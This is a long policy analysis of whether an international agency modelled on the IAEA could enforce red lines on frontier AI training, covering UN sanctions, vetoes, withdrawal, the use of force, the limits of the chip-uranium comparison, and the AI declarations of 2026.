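The largest AI data centre in the world could complete such a run in under three days if it used all its chips. Leading developers' runs are much bigger and last for months, but few would last as long as the Council took to act on Iran. Sanctions also take time to work. Iran kept enriching uranium for years after the Council first ordered it to stop.

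The agency could move much faster than the Security Council. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state five days to answer a complaint, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Executive Council has called for a challenge inspection. To stop a single training run, the agency would therefore have to rely on its own powers, such as pausing the run or refusing a chip licence.

The Council has a better chance against conduct that lasts, such as expelling inspectors or secretly building a data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt. A referral when the foundations are laid might produce sanctions before the chips are running. The Council's procedure allows it to act quickly. It acted within five days of North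 Korea's test because the permanent members agreed by then.

### When the offender has a veto

American and Chinese companies train most of the world's frontier models, and both countries can veto Security Council sanctions, including sanctions on themselves. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but this rule does not cover votes under Chapter VII, which the Council uses to impose sanctions.

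A permanent member can also protect others, as Russia protected Syria. If an American company ran a forbidden project in a Gulf state's data centre, the Gulf state would be the formal offender, but the United States could veto sanctions on the state or the company.

The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the other members can still put the case on the agenda. The General Assembly can also discuss it and recommend sanctions, but cannot order them. Since 2022 the Assembly has met after every veto, so the government that cast it must defend its vote or be seen to stay silent. This may embarrass a government that cares about its reputation, but it does not force anyone to switch off chips.

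The first proposal to remove the veto came in June 1946, before the IAEA existed. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. Violators would face swift punishment, and no state could use its veto to escape it. The Soviet Union refused because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and because most UN members sided with the Americans, so the Soviet government expected to lose any important vote. Its counterproposal was to ban the weapons first and keep the veto.

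The same objection applies to AI. The Charter cannot change unless all five permanent members ratify the amendment, and the two with the most to lose are the leading AI powers. A treaty could leave the Charter alone and set up its own council without a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes such a council. The draft comes from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for a ban on superintelligence. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and each member would have one vote. If all attend, eight votes would be enough to find a violation, demand that a state give up its AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

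Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council in which either power can block a finding. They argue that both countries need to take part and that a small body can act quickly. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, condemned Iran even though Russia and China objected. An AI treaty could likewise let a majority publish a finding, without adopting Baruch's whole scheme, and leave the penalties to whichever governments are willing to impose them.

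### Sanctions that return automatically

When the Council endorsed the agreement with Iran in 2015, it lifted its earlier sanctions but created a way to restore them, known as "snapback". A party that believed Iran was seriously breaking the agreement could notify the Council. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single veto was enough to bring the sanctions back.

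Britain, France and Germany gave notice in late August 2025. A resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief failed on 19 September (United Nations, *10168th Meeting (PM)*). China and Russia then sought a six-month extension and lost by nine votes to four, with two abstentions (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

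However, some governments refused to recognise them. According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, opponents called the notice "null and void". They objected that the three European governments had sided with the United States after it left the agreement, had kept some national sanctions, and had not first exhausted the agreed remedies. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) adds that China, Russia and Iran hold that the Council's work on the matter ended in October 2025. The Europeans and their supporters say that all the earlier sanctions are in force.

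The dispute has left the sanctions without proper supervision. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that oversees the sanctions and lost by 11 votes to two, according to Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026). But six months later the committee still had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

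States negotiating an AI treaty could avoid some of these problems. They could let the agency's finding trigger the sanctions, so that nobody could dispute an accuser's right to impose them. They could shorten the 30 days, which is longer than some training runs, and appoint the experts in advance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* suggests that the Council adopt generic resolutions before any case arises. These would not affect states in good standing, so governments could agree to them without naming an enemy. But this approach needs a clear definition of non-compliance, which is hard to write for most of the proposed red lines.

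Automatic sanctions also give the accusers more power. Under the rules for Iran, any one permanent member could have restored the sanctions by vetoing further relief, even if the other 14 members thought Iran innocent. Russia and China accepted that risk for Iran, which has no veto. China would be much less likely to accept a rule that let the United States trigger UN sanctions against it, and the United States would have the same worry about China.

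Sanctions may also drive the accused state out of the treaty. Iranian officials warned in 2025 that the return of UN sanctions could lead Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it did, the International Atomic Energy Agency would lose its legal right to inspect when inspections were most needed.

### Smaller penalties first

Gomes proposes a ladder of responses, so that the agency would not have to choose between doing nothing and going to the Council:

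1. After a first breach, the agency orders the state to correct it and monitors it more closely.
2. If the breach continues, the agency suspends the state's certificate, which restricts its connections to certified computing systems.
3. A serious or repeated breach goes to an international enforcement body. Governments may then respond together with export controls and cut the state off from shared computing power.

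The agency would look more closely at a state if its chips' behavior did not match its declarations or if it failed to send a scheduled report. Chips that missed a compliance check would lose some capabilities but not shut down immediately. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, since most late reports have innocent explanations.

The ladder's weakness is that a cheat can use the time between steps. Gomes sets no time limits, and an agency could hardly call a breach "sustained" within a 29-day training run. Serious breaches can go straight to the top step, but someone has to identify them quickly. The agency could reduce this risk by ordering an immediate pause as the first step and investigating afterwards. A pause of a few days could let rivals catch up with a guilty developer, but it would also cost an innocent one some money, so governments might demand compensation for false alarms.

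The agency or its members could also abuse the lower steps, which attract less attention than a UN vote. Gomes wants several governments to authorise each penalty, with tamper-evident records that independent auditors can examine. The powers would expire unless governments renewed them, and civil society groups could challenge decisions before a review body. Each of these safeguards makes wrongful penalties less likely but also delays justified ones. Gomes acknowledges that the third step also depends on the governments of chip-exporting countries, because the agency cannot impose export controls itself.

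### A coalition without the UN

Governments do not need the Council's permission to stop selling chips or to restrict visas and investment. Trade agreements may limit these measures, though the main world trade treaty has an exception for security interests. A coalition that included the chip-making countries could act within days, and no country outside it could veto the decision.

A coalition cannot oblige other countries to follow its treaty, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would nonetheless let only its parties own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that had never signed would have good legal grounds to object that other countries cannot abolish its right to own computers. Supporters of the draft can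 reply that superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people in countries that signed, and that any government may join. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and by applying pressure.

The coalition has much less to offer or threaten when one of its own leading members breaks the agreement. Finke considers an agreement among NATO countries and China in which nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. The great powers would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government values its reputation more while it profits from trade with the others, and Finke thinks those profits may not last once some countries have advanced AI and others do not.

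### Leaving the agreement

A state that expects punishment may prefer to withdraw first. Most arms control treaties allow this, because governments hesitate to join an agreement they can never leave. Omitting a withdrawal clause might not stop a state from leaving. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement came close to developing more advanced AI.

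The length of notice determines how long the other parties have to respond. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. That would let members leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. It is also far less than the 322 days the Council needed to impose sanctions on Iran. The 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues would just cover that delay.

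Finke worries most about a member being trapped in the agreement while an outsider overtakes it, whereas Scher and colleagues worry about a member leaving to build superintelligence. Their rule that a departing state must give up its large clusters is meant to prevent this, but a government that has decided to leave may refuse, and they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They mention two stronger options: switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them. Both would have to be in place long before any member wanted to leave.

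North Korea's withdrawal remains disputed, and according to Finke the UN does not recognise it as legitimate. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions of 2006 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left. The precedent supports them only in part, because the Council imposed those sanctions under the Charter, which binds all UN members. A coalition that relied on its own treaty would have no such authority over a former party.

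### Force against a violator

Scher and colleagues would let any party to the agreement take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, even if the target has not joined the agreement. These actions range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to air strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker has to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not seize territory or overthrow the government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

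The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but bombing a training run whose result nobody can predict goes well beyond that. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously. The parties cannot authorise such strikes in their own treaty either, because under Article 103 the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty.

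The draft also leaves room for error and abuse. Because of its presumption about intent, a fairly small illegal run could meet the first condition for an attack. The attacking state judges for itself whether force is necessary. The Executive Council reviews the decision afterwards, but if the review also requires consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike. Such judgments can go badly wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, but their investigators found no stockpiles.

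Scher and colleagues reply that governments will act in self-defence whatever a treaty allows, so it is better to set limits openly. They also argue that a clear threat would deter violators and make attacks less likely. Deterrence is plausible against a small state that wants a commercial advantage, but less convincing against a government that believes superintelligence will make it safe from all its enemies.

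Force has also tended to end inspections. Inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. Scher and colleagues list those strikes, and the attacks on Iran in June 2025, as precedents. Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Fifteen months later the agency still could not visit the bombed sites or verify how much of the uranium had survived. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the strikes illegal and quotes Iran's ambassador, who argued that the damage made safe access "materially impossible".

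Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips and perhaps the evidence of how they had been used, but not a copy of the model already moved elsewhere. A cyberattack would do less damage. The United States and Israel reportedly used a program called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. But a government that discovers hackers in its data centres may not know whether they came to stop a training run, steal the model or prepare for war.

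None of this would be much use against the United States or China, because a military attack on either could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues rely on both governments coming to believe that neither can win a race to superintelligence. A government that did not believe this would have little reason to fear the draft's last resort.

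## Where the comparison with nuclear safeguards holds and where it fails

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are the cases in which nuclear safeguards broke down. Supporters of an IAEA for AI can reply that nearly every other country has kept its promise not to build a bomb, and that an AI agency with a similar record would be well worth having. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. IAEA safeguards slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.
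2. AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that made this possible.
3. A similar agency could therefore slow the development of forbidden AI.

The first step is a claim about history, and alliances and national decisions may have contributed more to the outcome than safeguards did. A long list of similarities is not enough to support the second, because the comparison would fail if safeguards depended on one feature that AI lacks.

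### How much safeguards achieved

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 2026 there are nine. Five of them tested bombs before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Only North Korea joined and later tested a bomb, after announcing its withdrawal. Belfield defends the IAEA against critics who say it has already failed, writing that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. But an agency could do all of this well without being the reason that states don't acquire nuclear weapons.

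Most states that accept full inspections have already decided against the bomb or given in to an ally. Sweden dropped its weapons plans in the 1960s after a long debate at home. South Korea gave up a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976 because the United States, which protected it against North Korea, threatened to reconsider the alliance. In 1988 the United States pressed Taiwan to close a reactor after a Taiwanese scientist told the CIA about a secret weapons programme. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked its records and found no sign that it had held back any material, which reassured other countries but did not cause South Africa's decision to disarm.

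The inspectors' record of finding secret programmes is also mixed. In 1992 they took samples suggesting that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared. But Iraq's programme became known only after a war, and Libya disclosed its own in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. In Iran, Wasil recounts, whistleblowers revealed the programme before the inspectors investigated it.

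Safeguards still deserve some of the credit. A government that would rather not build a bomb may do so anyway if it suspects its neighbour of building one, and inspections can ease that suspicion. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival enrichment programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other, and then let the IAEA in too. Material accounting also makes it risky for a state to take plutonium or uranium from its civil plants. To avoid that risk, it has to build a second, secret supply. Pakistan, which never accepted full safeguards, needed about a decade to develop its enrichment programme. The equivalent for AI is a hidden data centre. The fastest builders have completed a large data centre in about four months, so safeguards on AI would gain the world much less time.

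The nuclear system also benefited from agreement among the great powers. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series* that until 2016 or 2017 the Security Council agreed on its resolutions on Iran and North Korea despite harsh differences on other matters. He said that consensus "is gone" and that he does not expect it back for a long time. An AI agency founded now would have to work without such a consensus.

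*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü is a former head of the chemical weapons agency, the OPCW. Robinson had already reaffirmed a call for an international AI safety body in 2024, on behalf of The Elders, a group of former leaders, because the promises made at the Seoul summit were only voluntary.

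The chemical weapons ban supports the case for internationally enforced AI red lines better than the rules on infectious disease do. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria, however, used chemical weapons after joining the treaty. The disease rules rely on governments to report outbreaks and give the World Health Organization no general right to inspect, so they are a precedent for sharing information but not for enforcing red lines.

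Wasil considers both the IAEA and the OPCW. Their inspectors give governments information they would otherwise lack, but enforcement depends on the great powers, and compliance rises and falls with governments' attitudes and interests, often over decades. Wasil treats the two agencies neither as a template nor as proof that such bodies fail. This seems a fair reading of the first step in the argument, which is that safeguards helped, but mainly where a government had its own reasons to comply or a powerful ally gave it some.

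### Chips and uranium

Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, rejects the comparison on the question of verification. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls verification of a comprehensive ban on AI "technically practically impossible" because advanced work may be secret and the technology has many users, spreads quickly and fits into all kinds of civilian and military systems. He adds that the Pentagon's position matters because the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

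Belfield argues that the process of producing an AI model is tangible, even if the finished model may not be. This responds to a common objection to the nuclear comparison, that AI is intangible software. If past growth continued, a leading training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did. It would need tens of millions of H100 equivalents and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. The number of sites to monitor is also manageable, since the world has about 440 power reactors and at most about three times as many data centres above 10 megawatts.

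Kozyulin's "impossible" is therefore too strong for the largest training runs, but closer to the truth for small runs and for bans on particular uses, where the number of users matters most.

A deeper flaw in comparing chips to uranium is that chips stay in the data centre while the model leaves as a file. Plutonium ends up inside the bomb, so an agency that accounts for all the plutonium has accounted for all the plutonium bombs. Chips correspond instead to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Belfield also makes this comparison, arguing that inspectors can monitor a training run as they monitor enrichment. But inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, whereas a training run need not leave anything at the site.

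This matters most when inspectors lose access. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which left the agency "effectively blind" in the country, according to NEI Magazine. Grossi told the Milken Institute (2026) that his inspectors used to seal and weigh Iran's enriched uranium and know where it was, but no longer do. If they return, they can weigh it again and compare the result with their last figure. But inspectors who returned to a data centre with 100,000 H100s after a month's absence might find every chip in place even though the owner had completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the meantime. An AI agency would need an unbroken record of how the chips were used, because counting them would not show what they did during the missing month.

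Missing chips are a shorter-lived problem than missing nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material missing from the accounts can remain dangerous for thousands of years. AI chips become uncompetitive within a few years, so a smuggled batch is a serious problem at first but matters less each year, unless better training methods make the old chips useful again.

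### Enrichment levels and a model's abilities

The line that nuclear inspectors enforce between peaceful and military uranium is partly a convention too, although it appears clear. The table shows how much of the work of making weapons-grade uranium a plant has done when it reaches each enrichment level. The work is calculated per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product, for a plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste.

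| Enrichment | Typical use | Share of the work needed for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fuel for power reactors | 67% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 89% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock in 2025 | 97% |
| 90% | Nuclear weapons | 100% |

A state that enriches uranium to 20 per cent under inspection can do almost nine tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters of a compute threshold can fairly point out that nuclear safeguards also rely on an imperfect numerical threshold.

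A limit on enrichment works because two laboratories that test the same sample of uranium will get nearly the same result, and the enrichment level won't change unless somebody processes the uranium again. A model's measured ability, however, can change when a tester rewords the question, gives the model better tools or lets it reason for longer. Uranium is also easy to make safe. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel, which the United States bought. Someone would have to enrich that uranium again to use it in weapons. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others have undone such training for less than a dollar.

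Training compute is easier to measure than ability, but its meaning changes. Suppose that the plutonium needed for a bomb fell as fast as the computing needed for a given AI capability, by two thirds a year. The IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg would shrink to 0.3 kg in three years:

8 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.3 kg

This is less than the 0.4 kg that went missing from the example plant in the first section, a loss that measurement error could explain. Nuclear safeguards have never had to handle such a change. The comparison holds much better for a few prohibited uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, where the line does not depend on a measurement. Even there, inspectors would have trouble looking inside a military command system.

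### Agreement on the danger

By the time governments founded the IAEA, everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Wasil cites scholars who argue that the agency needed this prior consensus about the existence and nature of the threat. Credible experts warn of catastrophe from AI, but others dispute whether, when and how it might happen.

Belfield replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply the evidence they still lack. A government that sees a model help a novice with a biological weapon would not need to rely on predictions. This was reasonable in 2024, when Belfield expected the AI safety institutes to test the next generation of models during 2025. Since then, companies and outside evaluators have run many such tests, but some of the most important results, on biology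 and on AI's contribution to its own development, have been ambiguous. Political leaders have not come to agree either. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that in September 2026 António Guterres warned of the risks of AI after President Trump had minimised them.

Nuclear history is less discouraging than Wasil's point suggests, because agreement on the danger did not produce controls quickly and was not the only reason for them. Governments knew about Hiroshima when they rejected the Baruch plan in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later. China and France did not join until 1992. The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which promised other countries reactors and medical isotopes. Many governments accepted inspections because they wanted the technology. Governments that want the benefits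 of AI could have a similar reason to accept inspections, provided the agency offered something they could not buy elsewhere.

### Private companies and armed forces

In the 1950s governments owned most of what the IAEA would inspect. Even in the United States, private companies could not own enriched uranium until 1964. AI development, by contrast, is led by private companies, whose researchers often understand the latest models better than any regulator does. But in a speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, Guterres argued that nuclear energy, aviation and medicine earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, and that AI companies should meet the same standard (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

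The comparison holds fairly well for inspecting private companies. Inspectors already visit private nuclear plants in countries such as Japan, and the OPCW has inspected private chemical factories since 1997. In each case the treaty binds the state, and the state requires its companies to admit inspectors. Belfield expects AI regulation to concern only five to ten very large companies, far fewer than the chemical industry has. The harder problem is that an AI company can send a copy of its model to another country in hours when its government tightens the rules, whereas a nuclear operator cannot move a reactor abroad. An agency would need to record the location of model weights as well as chips.

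The comparison fails most seriously on military use. Exempting the five nuclear-weapon states from full safeguards made some sense when the aim was to prevent more countries from getting the bomb. But two of those five, the United States and China, are also the leading AI powers, so an AI treaty that copied the exemption would exempt both from full safeguards.

States without nuclear weapons have an exemption too. Under the model safeguards agreement of 1972, they may withdraw material from inspection to power a submarine, but not to make a bomb. Australia and Brazil are preparing to be the first to use this clause. The IAEA can at least ask how much uranium a submarine reactor needs and when it will be returned. With AI, however, soldiers and civilians can use the same model in the same data centre at the same time. allAfrica (2026) reported that Guterres called for worldwide controls in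 July 2026, as chips designed for civilian use moved to the battlefield. If negotiators exempted military AI, inspectors would have to rely on a defence ministry's own account of how it was using its share of the chips.

The chemical weapons ban is a better precedent here. It binds all its members equally, and the United States and Russia both destroyed their declared stocks under inspection. But by the 1990s their generals had little use for chemical weapons, and few generals would say the same about AI.

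### Fifteen years to write the rules

Belfield finds the IAEA's slow start encouraging. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now carries out intrusive inspections, and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it. An AI agency could likewise begin with modest duties and add others as governments came to trust it.

Nuclear technology gave the IAEA time to do this, because a power station takes years to build and there were few of them in 1957. The agency needed 15 years to reach the model agreement of 1972. If the computing needed for a given AI capability fell by two thirds a year for that long, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 7 × 10¹⁸:

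10²⁶ ÷ 3¹⁵ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A single H100 could perform that in about five hours. The trend may well slow long before then, but an agency that waited for it to slow would be taking a risk.

International bodies can work faster than the IAEA did. The OPCW began inspections within months of the chemical weapons treaty taking effect in April 1997, because a preparatory commission had spent four years drafting procedures and training staff. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, can update technical standards quickly because a change adopted by two thirds of its council takes effect unless a majority of member states object. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs approval from a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. The aviation rule would be a better model for negotiators who wanted to lower a compute threshold every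 year.

### Grossi's doubts about controlling AI

Grossi, the head of the IAEA, does not advocate a similar agency for AI. "I am not a big supporter of what some call AI governance," he said in an interview of July 2026, published in Russian as RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). He argued that algorithms are too complex for anyone to lump together what is happening in Russia, China and the United States and claim to govern it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to obtain "certain minimum guarantees", as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

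RIA's headline describes Grossi as "against global control" of AI, but the phrase does not appear in his quoted remarks. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), which relied on the same interview, more cautiously describes him as sceptical. He accepts at least one limit, saying in RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026) that the final decision must remain with a human. His comparison with Rosatom also undermines his scepticism, since the IAEA obtains its guarantees from nuclear companies through binding agreements with their governments.

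His remarks to the Council on Foreign Relations in April fit this milder reading. He said that international bodies work "very, very well" when their members have agreed on a clear objective and the body provides a service that no country can provide alone. He named the agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications. He added that people also want new bodies for subjects such as AI, but that this was "a bigger debate". He seems to object to a single authority with a vague mandate over all of AI. An agency that checks a short list of prohibitions would have a far narrower mandate.

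Grossi was also running for UN Secretary-General. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, so he had reason to avoid offending the United States, China or Russia. The candidate in a widely published AFP report of September 2026, which appeared in English as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), was one of his rivals. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version, identifies her as Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated. She called for an agreement between the United States and China. La Nación's *Grossi expuso su visión de la ONU en una columna* (2026) reports that Grossi had seven supporters before that week's straw poll.

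### Lessons that do not depend on uranium

Some of the IAEA's methods work because of the physics of uranium. Others reflect how governments deal with each other and would be useful to an AI agency even if chips had nothing in common with uranium.

A state may refuse inspectors because of their nationality. Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that Iran would never admit American inspectors, because it "is not a defeated power", but that all sides accepted a role for the IAEA in any new agreement. Rivals of similar strength can manage without a neutral agency. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, while the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Each side accepted the other's inspectors because it could send its own in return. Scher and colleagues propose using American and Chinese inspectors,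 but a middle-sized state with one large data centre would get nothing in return for admitting them, so it would have more reason to prefer neutral ones.

Grossi's experience in Ukraine suggests how such a body could act when its members disagree. After Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022, he proposed an exclusion zone around it, but the armies objected that this would restrict their movements. He then drafted rules that nobody should fire at the plant or use it as a base for attacks. Neither government would sign a document with the other, so he announced the rules himself at the Security Council, and neither objected. Attacks did not stop completely, but the IAEA has kept staff at the plant since September 2022. The head of an AI agency could likewise publish a rule and keep inspectors in a data centre while governments were still arguing about a treaty.

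An agreement can also be worthwhile if it does not last. Wasil discusses a proposal by Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI safety institute, for an "island", a secure international laboratory that would be the only place where anyone could develop superintelligence. Wasil expects political tensions to end such an arrangement eventually, perhaps after 10, 30 or 50 years, but by then its researchers might have learned how to control the technology. By this standard, the safeguards system that North Korea left after 17 years may still have been worthwhile for the time it gained. This argument would be weak, however, if researchers made no progress in the meantime.

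The IAEA also runs an emergency centre, which passes on information during a nuclear accident and lets countries ask for help. Wasil suggests a similar centre for AI, with crisis channels between governments and emergency plans at AI companies. Governments could open one without agreeing on any red lines, and its staff would learn which incidents countries were willing to report.

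## Which states would join, and on what terms

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, much like the crisis channels Wasil suggests. Neither has offered to let an agency inspect its data centres. A treaty with inspections could start with nearly every state, with the United States and China alone, or with a group of willing governments.

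### All states, two states or a club

A universal treaty would be the best way to stop companies from avoiding the bans by moving abroad, since they would usually face the same bans there. But its terms would have to suit the most reluctant government whose membership matters, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council could still veto action against themselves. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a UN member, and China would object if Taiwan signed as a state. The IAEA has worked around this problem and still applies nuclear safeguards in Taiwan under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States.

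An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 72 per cent of it is in the United States and roughly 9 per cent in China, which leaves 19 per cent for everyone else. Each government could check on the other, and no third country would have to consent. But that 19 per cent amounts to about 4.2 million H100 equivalents. Someone who gathered one per cent of them could complete the larger of the two training runs used as examples above, 10²⁶ FLOP, in about ten weeks:

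2.9 million chip-days ÷ 42,000 chips ≈ 69 days

The two powers would therefore need other countries to join, by offering them something or putting pressure on them.

A club of states could start soonest, because only its members have to agree. Its main power would be to control access to its members' markets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre 2026). That would put commercial pressure on an American developer, but a club without the United States could not inspect the developer's data centres or stop it from using a dangerous model internally.

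Earlier weapons bans also failed to attract some of the most heavily armed states. Dozens of states have joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, but none of them has any. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines achieved more, because many of its members had mines to destroy, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Estonia and Latvia left it in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia. An AI treaty could lose members in the same way if they had to give up a useful kind of AI while their rivals kept it.

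### What governments signed in 2026

The official text closest to the four-part design is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

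Such an institution would be an AI agency, the second part of the design, and convening states would be a first step towards the fourth part. But the signatories commit only to exploring the idea. An institution that "enables" verification would not have to inspect anything itself, and the text does not specify who would set the thresholds or what states would do once convened. It states the principle that AI must remain under human control, but does not name any prohibited uses or capabilities or mention chips.

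The number of signatories grew, so any count needs a date. The list of 21 September has 22 names but covers only 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. On 24 September, Aguirre put the number at 22 countries, which may be a count of names. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

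Britain, France, Japan, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, did not sign.

The Paris text is more practical than the September Call. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building ways to shut down the models they control, including during training. Governments commit to protecting whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

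However, they retreat from the Call's position on an international institution, and recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The safety standards would come from "competent national authorities", so an American company's duties would depend largely on what the US government chose to require.

Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed in Paris. But its declarations are not binding, and it works by consensus, so the compact will probably contain only what the most reluctant member accepts.

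The UN General Assembly created two other bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September 2026, according to Aguirre, the panel warned that current safeguards are "unravelling". The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for discussion. Neither body can inspect a data centre, and both exclude military AI.

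| Text or body | Red lines | Checks | Access to chips | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Human control, as a principle | An institution for states to explore | Nothing | Institution convenes states |
| Paris Declaration | None | National authorities, independent evaluators | Nothing | Reports and alerts |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Human control, as a principle | Independent checks | Nothing announced | Disclosure of incidents |
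| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | Scientific assessments | Nothing | Discussion |
| US–Chinese agreements of 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Nothing | Nothing | Direct warnings |

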